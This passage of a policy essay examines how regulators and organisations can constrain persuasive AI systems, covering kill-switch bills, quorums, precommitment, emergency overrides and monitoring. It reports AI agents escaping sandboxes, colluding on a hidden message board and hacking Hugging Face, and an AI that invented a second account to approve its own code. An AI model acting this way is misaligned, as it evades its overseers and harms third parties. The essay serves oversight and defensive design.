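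The accord's wording is just as loose. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a writer whose team negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, by contrast, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. They use the word "will" just once, in a promise to meet regularly. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

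The state measures are firmer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. These reports make officials less dependent on what a company chooses to share, though the company still has to notice the incident and classify it correctly. The yearly audits in Illinois SB 315 go further because someone outside the company conducts them.

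Congress could weaken both. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she had not published the new text by 26 November. Lau and colleagues report that the other sponsor had not agreed to the change.

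The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the European market, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

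The power to evaluate a model directly addresses regulators' dependence on the industry's information, provided the AI Office has enough skilled staff to use it. However, the Act mostly permits the Commission to act but doesn't require it to. A provider may therefore only need to convince officials that the evidence is unclear and that they should wait for another report, rather than that its model is safe.

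### The power to order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar power in the United States. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the act would apply only if the system earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting other officials, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

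Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not apply to the kind of incident that prompted it.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, but on 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final AI law should contain.

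A separate proposal from Senator John Kennedy would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. In September, Kennedy tried to speed it through the Senate under a procedure that requires every senator's consent. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that one senator, Rand Paul, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked the attempt. Refusing is usually the safe choice for a gatekeeper, but in this case the proposal being refused was itself a safeguard.

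An official with the power to order a shutdown would still find that power hard to use. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that businesses could lose systems they depend on overnight. This happened on a small scale to Anthropic's customers in June, when an order aimed at foreign nationals cut off everyone. An official considering a shutdown would hear from the developer and many of its customers, most of them with honest reasons to object, and the system would keep running in the meantime.

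## Requiring several people to agree

Organisations that handle weapons, money or software have long required several people to agree, so that they don't rely on one persuadable person. Under dual control, an action needs the separate agreement of two or more people. Separation of duties splits a job into stages so that, for instance, someone who requests a payment can't also approve it. A quorum sets how many members of a group must agree, such as any three of five, so the group can still act when a member is away.

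How much protection these rules give depends mostly on whether the people involved would make the same mistake.

### How the rules work in practice

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone where they could tamper with a weapon or a critical component. Both members of a team must hold a reliability certificate and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the area can't team up with someone inside it. Each member must step in to stop an unauthorised act and report it. The Air Force also separates duties by barring the people who store the tamper-evident seals from installing them.

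Missile silos add a physical barrier. As The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains, a launch requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time, so an officer who has decided to launch can't do it alone.

Cryptographers can split a single key in a similar way, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. If three of five holders must agree, the method hides a secret number as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and reveal the secret, but two points are consistent with every possible secret.

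Many software teams block changes to their main code until someone other than the author has approved them. AI agents can defeat the purpose of this rule. If a developer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, the record lists an author and a reviewer, but only one person has looked at the code.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies dual control to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from CCTV footage against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This category excludes identification that is not remote, and the European Commission gives the example of a stadium gate where people step up to a camera.

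The paragraph, as reproduced by the compliance company Blue Note Logic, makes a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In those fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The paragraph doesn't say whether the second person may see the first person's answer, which can make a considerable difference.

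### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly agrees to 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly agree to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If the errors are correlated, the general formula is:

chance that both wrongly agree = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each person's error rate and r is the correlation, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is:

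0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%

The second approver then removes a little under half of the wrong approvals, instead of nine-tenths.

One way to get a correlation of 0.5 is for the approvers to share a single judgement on half of the harmful requests and judge the other half independently. Adding more approvers then hardly helps. Even if five had to agree, they would still approve about 5% of harmful requests, because all five would make the same decision on half of the requests.

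Dual control also blocks more good requests. If each approver independently refuses 5% of them by mistake, requiring both to approve blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If their mistaken refusals have a correlation of 0.5, more of them overlap and the figure falls to about 7.4%.

A quorum can reduce both kinds of error. The table uses the same error rates and assumes that members err independently and that each considers every request.

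| Who must agree | Harmful requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two | 1% | 9.75% |
| All of five | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| Any two of five | 8.1% | 0.003% |

Requiring three of five approvers to agree leads to fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals than requiring two of two, though it takes up five people's time. Requiring only two of five is hardly safer than having a single approver, because any of ten pairs could wrongly approve a request. It may be worse in practice if the requester can choose whom to ask and leave out the most sceptical members.

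### Two thefts from groups of approvers

Cryptocurrency companies often protect their funds with quorums, and thieves have beaten some of them. Drift, a trading platform, let any two of the five members of its security council approve an action. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports that the thieves used a feature of the Solana network to trick the council into approving transactions weeks in advance. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, two members unwittingly signed away control of the platform. Their signatures would normally have expired after about 90 seconds, but the feature kept them valid indefinitely.

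The other three members could do little. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* found that on 27 March, as part of a planned change to the council, Drift had removed a waiting period that typically lasted 24 to 72 hours.

The exchange Bybit lost nearly $1.5 billion in 2025 even though several people had to sign the transfer. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the attackers had compromised the signing interface that all the signers used. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that the interface displayed a legitimate transaction, and that the signers gave their approval without checking the full details on their separate hardware device. Another signer looking at the same screen would have added almost no protection.

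Both groups failed because they were deceived about the request, not because they were persuaded. But a persuasive argument that reaches every approver could defeat a quorum in much the same way.

### What makes approvers fail together

A board has a weakness similar to Bybit's if one AI system briefs all its directors. If the system leaves out a bad test result, none of the directors will know to ask about it. At least one director should therefore work from a different source, such as the raw results or an outside evaluator's report.

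Accurate information doesn't help if every approver hears the same bad argument and finds it convincing. An organisation could keep one approver out of the conversation and give that person only the request and the evidence. It could also rotate reviewers, or draw them at random from a pool hidden from the AI system. The system would then have less chance to tailor its case to a particular person or build trust over months. But a new reviewer knows less about the project and may miss something a regular one would catch.

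Deference to whoever decides first is another cause. In English breast screening, two experts read each woman's mammograms. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women to test whether seeing the first reader's decision affected the second's. Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no problem, seeing the decision made practically no difference.

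The second readers apparently deferred to the first reader's alarms but not to their all-clears. This is the safer bias for a gatekeeper because it leads to extra refusals rather than extra approvals. However, most screening centres either always hid the first decision or never did, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

Deference seems to be stronger among forensic examiners who decide whether a bullet was fired from a given gun. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes the only study of second opinions in this field. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The effect was greater when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so it can't show whether the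 extra disagreements caught errors.

Scurich and Albright call a second opinion of this kind "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it makes one judgement look like two. They cite an examiner who wrongly matched a bullet in a 2023 proficiency test. A colleague who knew the examiner's conclusion had confirmed it "without any further discussion". In a Rhode Island case, three examiners agreed that bullets matched when they could not have, because they came from different types of gun.

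Approvers should therefore record a decision before they learn what anyone else thinks. That is easy for code reviewers but awkward for a board, whose members are supposed to deliberate. Directors could vote in writing, discuss the case and then vote again, so that anyone who changed their mind would have to explain why.

Separating people doesn't make their errors fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. A second examiner working blind would have repeated about 19% of those errors, roughly twice as many as if the errors were independent. This is equivalent to a correlation of:

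(0.19 − 0.088) / (1 − 0.088) ≈ 0.11

That is far below 0.5, so it is well worth keeping approvers apart. But a persuasive system, unlike a fingerprint, can argue back, so it might produce a higher correlation even among people who never met.

Approvers who work for the same company may also share a reason to say yes. Two Anthropic employees who both had to approve a release might both lose money if it were delayed. Adding someone whose pay and career don't depend on the release would help more than adding a third employee.

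A system could also invent one of the approvers, as Mythos 5 did when it created a second account to vouch for its own code. In the journalist Sean Mitchell's *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (2026), the security executive Zain Javed recommends using a second approver who is independent of the requester and checking requests through a channel the requester doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file. He would treat an endorsement that arrives with the request as a reason to slow down.

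### Whether second checkers relax

People may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. Hospitals have studied this for years, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before one gives it.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36 of them. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate, and each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

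When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have picked doses they were unsure about, or the more careful nurses may have asked for a second check more often. The study shows that a rule can produce many second checks, almost none of them independent. Its 36 cases are too few to show much about how well independent checks work.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies by Koyama and colleagues, found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. In one simulation, 33% of nurses in the double-check group noticed a wrong dose and all of them noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of nurses checking alone. But the two groups handled different medicines, and the study had only 43 pairs of nurses. Other research in the review suggests that two checkers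 may each leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may not correct senior ones.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, replied that hospitals should keep using independent double checks judiciously. This is a fair point, since a lack of good studies doesn't show that a check is useless.

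Double checks may work better when hospitals require fewer of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, found that nurses skip checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or can't find a free colleague, and when the risk seems low. They recommend concentrating double checks on higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. A company could similarly require a second approver before an AI agent wipes a production database, but not before it edits a text file.

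Breast screening gives better evidence that an independent second person can help. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. Second readers who couldn't see the first decision found another 82, an increase of 13%. They also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. These readers were trained and knew what they were looking for, which is often not true of someone approving an agent's work.

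The evidence on code review is mixed. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) cites a finding that changes with few reviewers are more likely to introduce new defects. But *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) found that the more people an author invited, the more of them failed to respond. It also cites research linking more invited reviewers to more defects. That link may not be causal, because authors may invite more people to review difficult changes.

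Each extra reviewer also tends to find fewer new problems. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) used a computer model of code inspection and found that two to four inspectors gave the best balance of effort and time. Beyond seven, the number of defects found hardly rose, because the inspectors mostly found the same ones.

Assigning a review to one person can counter the tendency to leave it to someone else. At Meta, some code changes went to a whole team, with no individual responsible. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that when the company also assigned each of these changes to one reviewer, chosen at random from three suitable ones, review time fell by 11.6%. Reviewers spent no less time on each review, but the study measured speed and didn't show that they caught more defects.

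### One AI against five people

Defenders of the AI-box argument object that a committee of five is still five persuadable people, so an argument that works on one may work on all of them. The reply is that the AI has to persuade all five before any of them reports it, whereas a lone gatekeeper who gives in has no colleague to raise the alarm.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system can persuade 80% of the people it approaches, and that half of those who refuse also report the attempt. Each person therefore has an 80% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of refusing quietly and a 10% chance of reporting. If the system approaches five people and their responses are independent, the chance that all five agree is:

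0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

At least one person will report the attempt about 41% of the time.

With a quorum of three, the system does much better, getting at least three votes 94% of the time if reports don't stop the process. If a single report is enough to stop it, the system's chance of success falls to 58%, or to 70% if it can approach members one at a time and stop after the third yes. An organisation that uses a quorum should therefore send every request to all the members at once and let any one of them halt it.

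The reply's weak point is its assumption that people who refuse will report. A director who turns down a plausible proposal may just think it is a bad idea. Hackenburg and colleagues' volunteers were very poor at telling whether their partner had lied, so people may resist an argument without realising that anyone was trying to mislead them. A log of refused requests would help, because the system could not then take the same request to a new approver as though nobody had turned it down.

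Even so, the objection is right about a system whose arguments work on nearly everyone. If it persuades 99% of people, it will get all five votes about 95% of the time. No experiment has shown an AI that persuasive. In Liu and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got people to choose a wrong answer less than half the time. At that rate, five people who judged independently would all give in only about 2% of the time.

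## Limits that hold whatever any individual decides

Adding approvers helps little against a system whose arguments work on nearly everyone. Other limits hold even when someone gives in. A bank vault with a time lock, for example, stays shut until morning no matter how convincing a clerk finds a stranger's reasons for opening it at midnight.

A constraint is independent of individual firmness if persuading any one person is not enough to lift it. It depends on what each person has the power to do, so a clerk who cannot open a vault alone guards it equally well whether weak-willed or stubborn. The constraint need not be impossible to lift, because a large enough group can nearly always lift it. For example, a rule that three people must approve an action meets the definition, but it no longer prevents the action once all three are persuaded.

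### Gaining strength by giving up choices

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why having fewer choices can help a negotiator. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows this, he can hold out for more. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Even a timid agent who hates to disappoint anyone has no authority to offer more.

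Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He added that intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages in bargaining. Likewise, a boxed AI can't get released by a guard who has no power to open the box, however well it argues. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled constantly seeing his idea at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations, though his recollection isn't a test of the idea.

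A safety limit holds whether or not the AI system knows about it, unlike a bargaining commitment, which works only if the other side knows. But a system that knows about the limit may stop arguing and look for a way around it.

Precommitment means giving up in advance the power to make a later choice, or making that choice costly. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this story central to his work on precommitment and at first treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. He revised that view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer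 to the truth, and pointed out that Ulysses had also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

Limits in AI oversight are often meant to bind someone other than whoever sets them. If a company takes away an engineer's power to switch off monitoring, the limit works because the engineer can't reverse it. A company has more trouble binding itself because it can reverse its own limits, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

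### When each decision is sensible

A gatekeeper might need a fixed rule even if nobody could fool them. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer people not to build houses on a flood plain. If people build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams, and people build because they know this.

With some invented figures, suppose living on the plain is worth $3 million to the residents, dams would cost taxpayers $5 million, and an unprotected flood would do $8 million of damage. Once the houses exist, the overall results are:

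with dams: 3 − 5 = −$2 million

without dams: 3 − 8 = −$5 million

The government builds the dams, and society loses $2 million. If a law prevented it from building them, nobody would want to live there and society would lose nothing. The government made the right choice at each point and still got a worse result than a rule would have produced.

Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended rules for policymakers, but not because officials are "stupid or evil". Their argument applies to a regulator who decides product by product whether a shutdown would do more harm than good. A developer who expects this has a reason to get hospitals and banks to depend on a product before the regulator examines it. By then, leaving the product on sale may really be the better choice. A rule requiring approval before sale removes the developer's reason to build up that dependence early.

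The argument assumes that people anticipate the decision and act on that expectation. It is weaker for a single permission prompt, where the agent may have no plan beyond the next command.

### Five ways to take the decision away from one person

The simplest limit is to deny the person the system talks to the authority to grant its requests. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that instructors could not change a grade once the university had recorded it. A student could convince an instructor that the grade was unfair, but the instructor could do nothing about it. In the same way, an AI company could let any engineer stop a training run but allow only a separate team to restart one. An agent that convinced the engineer to support a restart would still need the team's approval. The engineer may then persuade the team, so the team needs its own evidence.

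An organisation can also withhold the credential, tool or network route that an action needs. Suppose a coding agent persuades a developer that it should wipe the company's production database. If neither of them has the database password, the agent can't wipe the database even if the developer clicks "allow". But if the developer has the password, they can paste it into the conversation, so the limit again depends on one person. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to machines after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it has built network controls meant to ensure that one compromised program or service isn't enough to reach the internet.

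A time lock delays the effect of a gatekeeper's approval. Schelling's example is the bank vault. Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress set rules for taxes, spending and the money supply that would take effect only after two years. An AI developer could similarly wait a week between approving the publication of a model's weights and publishing them. This protects against a bad approval only if somebody has a reason to review the approval during that week and can cancel it. The delay also needs protection, since Drift, the cryptocurrency platform, had removed its waiting period before the theft. One solution is to apply the full delay to any proposal to shorten it.

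Organisations can also decide in advance how they will respond to a measured event. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule doesn't have to require the same action every time. A rule for floods could be "no flood relief, period", or it could set different responses for different circumstances. Both are rules because policymakers don't choose the response after the flood.

OpenAI had let its staff decide whether to stop a test after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

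The new rule reverses the default, so the run is supposed to be paused if a responder is unsure or does nothing. But a responder can still declare the alert false, so a system that could influence that judgement could keep running. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

An episode on 20 September shows why this could matter. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes what appears to be the same breach, in which OpenAI's monitors flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim, which no court has tested, that the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours. If the 30-minute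 rule applied to the alert, OpenAI should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach unless someone had shown that the alert was false.

Finally, an outside body or the hardware can enforce a limit. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on who can use advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres serving companies based in China, Russia and about 20 other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply such a data centre if it would give those companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A customer who persuades a data centre's manager to ignore this limit still hasn't persuaded the exporter or the department.

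Hardware can help enforce the limit, but so far it mostly provides information. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, so the Commerce Department can audit them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

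The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to track advanced chips. Its strictest option would make each chip signal its own location. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told one of the bill's sponsors, though not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. A smuggler can still use a chip that reports its location unless someone acts on the report.

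### Testing a constraint

The answers to five questions show how far a constraint depends on any individual: who can lift it, how many of them must agree, how fast they can act, whose information they would rely on, and who would notice. The table gives typical answers.

| Constraint | Who can lift it? | How many must agree? | How fast? | On whose information? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
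| Approval prompt | The user | One | Seconds | Mostly the agent's | Often nobody, unless software keeps a log |
| Sandbox | Whoever administers it, sometimes the same user | Often one | Minutes | The user's, or the agent's | A security team, if there is one |
| Company safety policy | Usually the board | A majority | Days or weeks | Mostly the staff's | Employees, and outsiders if the policy is public |
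| Statute | The legislature | A majority, often in two chambers | Usually months or years | That of officials, companies and their critics | The press and anyone the law affects |
| Compute limit (the US chip rule) | The Commerce Department or Congress | A few senior officials, or a majority of Congress | Days or weeks for a department, longer for Congress | Mostly that of chip companies and officials | Chip companies and the press |

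An approval prompt clearly doesn't limit an AI that can persuade the user. A sandbox can be just as weak or much stronger, depending on who can change it. A developer who runs one on their own laptop can open it as easily as they can click "allow". In a company where a separate security team runs the sandbox and two of its members must approve any change, persuading the developer hardly helps.

Formally, a company policy holds whatever any individual decides, because no director can change it alone. But the directors may all rely on the same summary and have the same reason to want a change, so requiring several of them to agree may protect the policy less than it appears to.

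The compute limit is less firm than it looks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the chip rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, while the public comment period runs for 60 days. A department that can tighten a limit this quickly may also be able to loosen one quickly. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work. This suggests that persuading one Commerce official would not have stopped the rule, though persuading someone higher up might have.

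The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip controls from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. Those controls had been ineffective for nearly two years without being repealed. The test should therefore also cover who can decide not to enforce a limit. That may be a single official, even when repealing the limit would take a majority of Congress.

### Amending the rule

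People wrote these rules and can change them. A system that can't persuade a user might persuade the administrator who sets the user's permissions, or the executive who instructs the administrator, and so on. Schelling saw the same problem in bargaining. In his example, a house buyer could bet a third party $5,000 that he would pay no more than $16,000. The seller could then offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, freeing the buyer to pay more. Schelling wrote that such a contract merely tends "to shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation".

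That shift can still be valuable. If the third party is hard to reach, the commitment holds unless undoing it is worth the trouble of reaching them, and bets with many people would be even harder to undo. Schelling also imagined institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A user approving a command has no such reputation to protect, but a standards body or an outside auditor might.

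Someone who wants a rule changed must usually persuade people who are slower, more numerous and harder to reach than the original gatekeeper. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change and simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one. An AI system that can persuade a tired developer in five minutes may be unable to hold a legislature's attention for months, and it would also have to convince people who have never dealt with it.

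*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, discusses a related philosophical objection that it calls the "non-bindingness problem", roughly that people who can release themselves from a commitment were never bound. It replies that whether someone is committed often lies outside their control. This is plainly true of a clerk at a time lock, but less true of a board that can vote tomorrow to change its own policy.

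The objection does expose a real danger. Persuading a rule-maker can gain a system far more than persuading a user, because a single bad amendment can let through every later request of the same kind. Those who write rules therefore need more protection than those who apply them. A system might also persuade rule-makers to reinterpret an existing rule. Schelling described how a bargainer may free an opponent from a commitment by showing him that it doesn't apply. An agent might similarly argue that copying its weights to a backup server doesn't count as releasing them. A rule that names the servers allowed to hold the weights is harder to reinterpret this way than one that forbids "release".

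### Emergency overrides

Almost every organisation keeps some way to set a rule aside quickly. Even Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be hard to change "in all but emergency situations". A persuasive system then only has to convince someone that there is an emergency, so whether the rule holds depends on the override.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an article with the same title as Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Their captain, tied to the mast, is ordering them to untie him, but he told them earlier what to do if this happened. A captain might also shout because he has seen a rock ahead, and a crew that ignores everything he says could wreck the ship.

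Odysseus's rowers had wax in their ears but could still see rocks, so they could check for that danger without listening to him. An organisation can likewise require evidence of an emergency from a source other than the system asking for the override. If an agent says that a hospital's records will be lost unless it gets wider access within ten minutes, someone should phone the hospital.

Separating emergency powers to tighten a limit from powers to loosen it also helps. Many people could have the power to stop a system immediately, while nobody could grant it new access without the normal delay. Most emergencies involving a dangerous system probably call for stopping it, but some don't, because cutting off a system that other people depend on can also do harm. For those cases, an override could allow one named action, expire after an hour and notify people outside the team.

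The objection still holds for many ordinary arrangements. If one night-shift engineer can open a sandbox in an emergency, the sandbox depends on that engineer, even if the company requires several signatures during the day. The five questions should cover the override too. If staff use an override every week, it is part of the normal procedure, even if it is documented as an emergency measure.

### Blocking good actions

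A limit that no argument can change will hold even when there is a good reason to change it. In Schelling's account, two bargainers who commit themselves by letter before hearing from each other may lose a sale that both wanted. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" over "never" for their AI assistant, possibly for this reason.

Whether a complete ban is better than a human gatekeeper depends on the stakes. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the gatekeeper approves 30% of the harmful requests and 95% of the good ones. For every 100 requests, the gatekeeper approves on average:

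99 × 0.95 = 94.05 good requests

1 × 0.30 = 0.30 harmful requests

A ban approves no requests, good or harmful. It is better only if one harmful approval does more than 94.05 / 0.30 ≈ 314 times as much harm as one good approval does good. Reading an extra folder would rarely reach this ratio, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model easily could. If the gatekeeper approved only 1% of harmful requests, the ratio would rise to about 9,400, so a ban is harder to justify when the gatekeeper approves fewer harmful requests. The calculation leaves out Kydland and Prescott's point that a ban may discourage people from making harmful requests.

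Rigid rules are most dangerous when the rule itself is a mistake. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza, who cited the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel as rulers who couldn't repeal their own laws. In that story, jealous officials persuade King Darius to ban prayer to anyone but the king for 30 days. Daniel prays anyway, and Darius, who wants to spare him but can't, has him thrown to the lions. The bar on repeal didn't stop the officials from persuading Darius to pass the law, and it then kept him from undoing it.

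A slow process for amending a rule is better than none, since it lets people correct a mistake without letting them act on the first convincing argument. Organisations can also keep absolute limits few and narrow. For example, an absolute ban on publishing model weights blocks very little of an agent's useful work, unlike a ban on sending any file.

### The Hugging Face incident

A limit that resists persuasion can still break technically, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 while testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and many of the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service had limited internet access.

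The agents found flaws in the service that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, before it understood how serious the breach was. Within days, the agents had found new ways through. They then used exposed login details and further unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold answers to their test. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

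The agents crossed the barrier without persuading any person to let them through. One suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or object. Another rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the group carried on with the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written after its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, also describes a coordinated attack lasting several days.

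Agents influenced one another. One hesitated because the attack on Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. The second agent had no authority to give permission, and the urgency of its message resembled the false emergency that makes human overrides risky.

The incident also shows a limit to Schelling's argument, because closing off persuasion may just push systems like OpenAI's agents towards a technical route. A house seller who can't get more than $16,000 will usually take it or find another buyer, but the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept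 going because they expected an extra check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

OpenAI is therefore training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. In a later test, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and a weak sandbox is still weak even if models are less likely to attack it.

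A second safeguard can give staff time to act after a technical limit fails. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after they escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If that alert had been rated among the most severe, the new rule would have required a pause within another 30 minutes unless someone had shown the alert to be false. The replay probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

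## Beatable checks as a source of delay

A check that a determined system will eventually get past can still be worth having if it holds until someone can step in. Engineers who protect buildings work on this assumption. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency warns operators of nuclear sites that "All barriers can eventually be defeated". Barriers are meant to give guards time to stop an intruder.

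Friction is the time, effort and exposure that a check imposes on anyone who tries to pass it, whether or not it stops them. A locked door mainly adds time and effort for a burglar, and a busy street outside adds exposure.

### Safes rated by the minute

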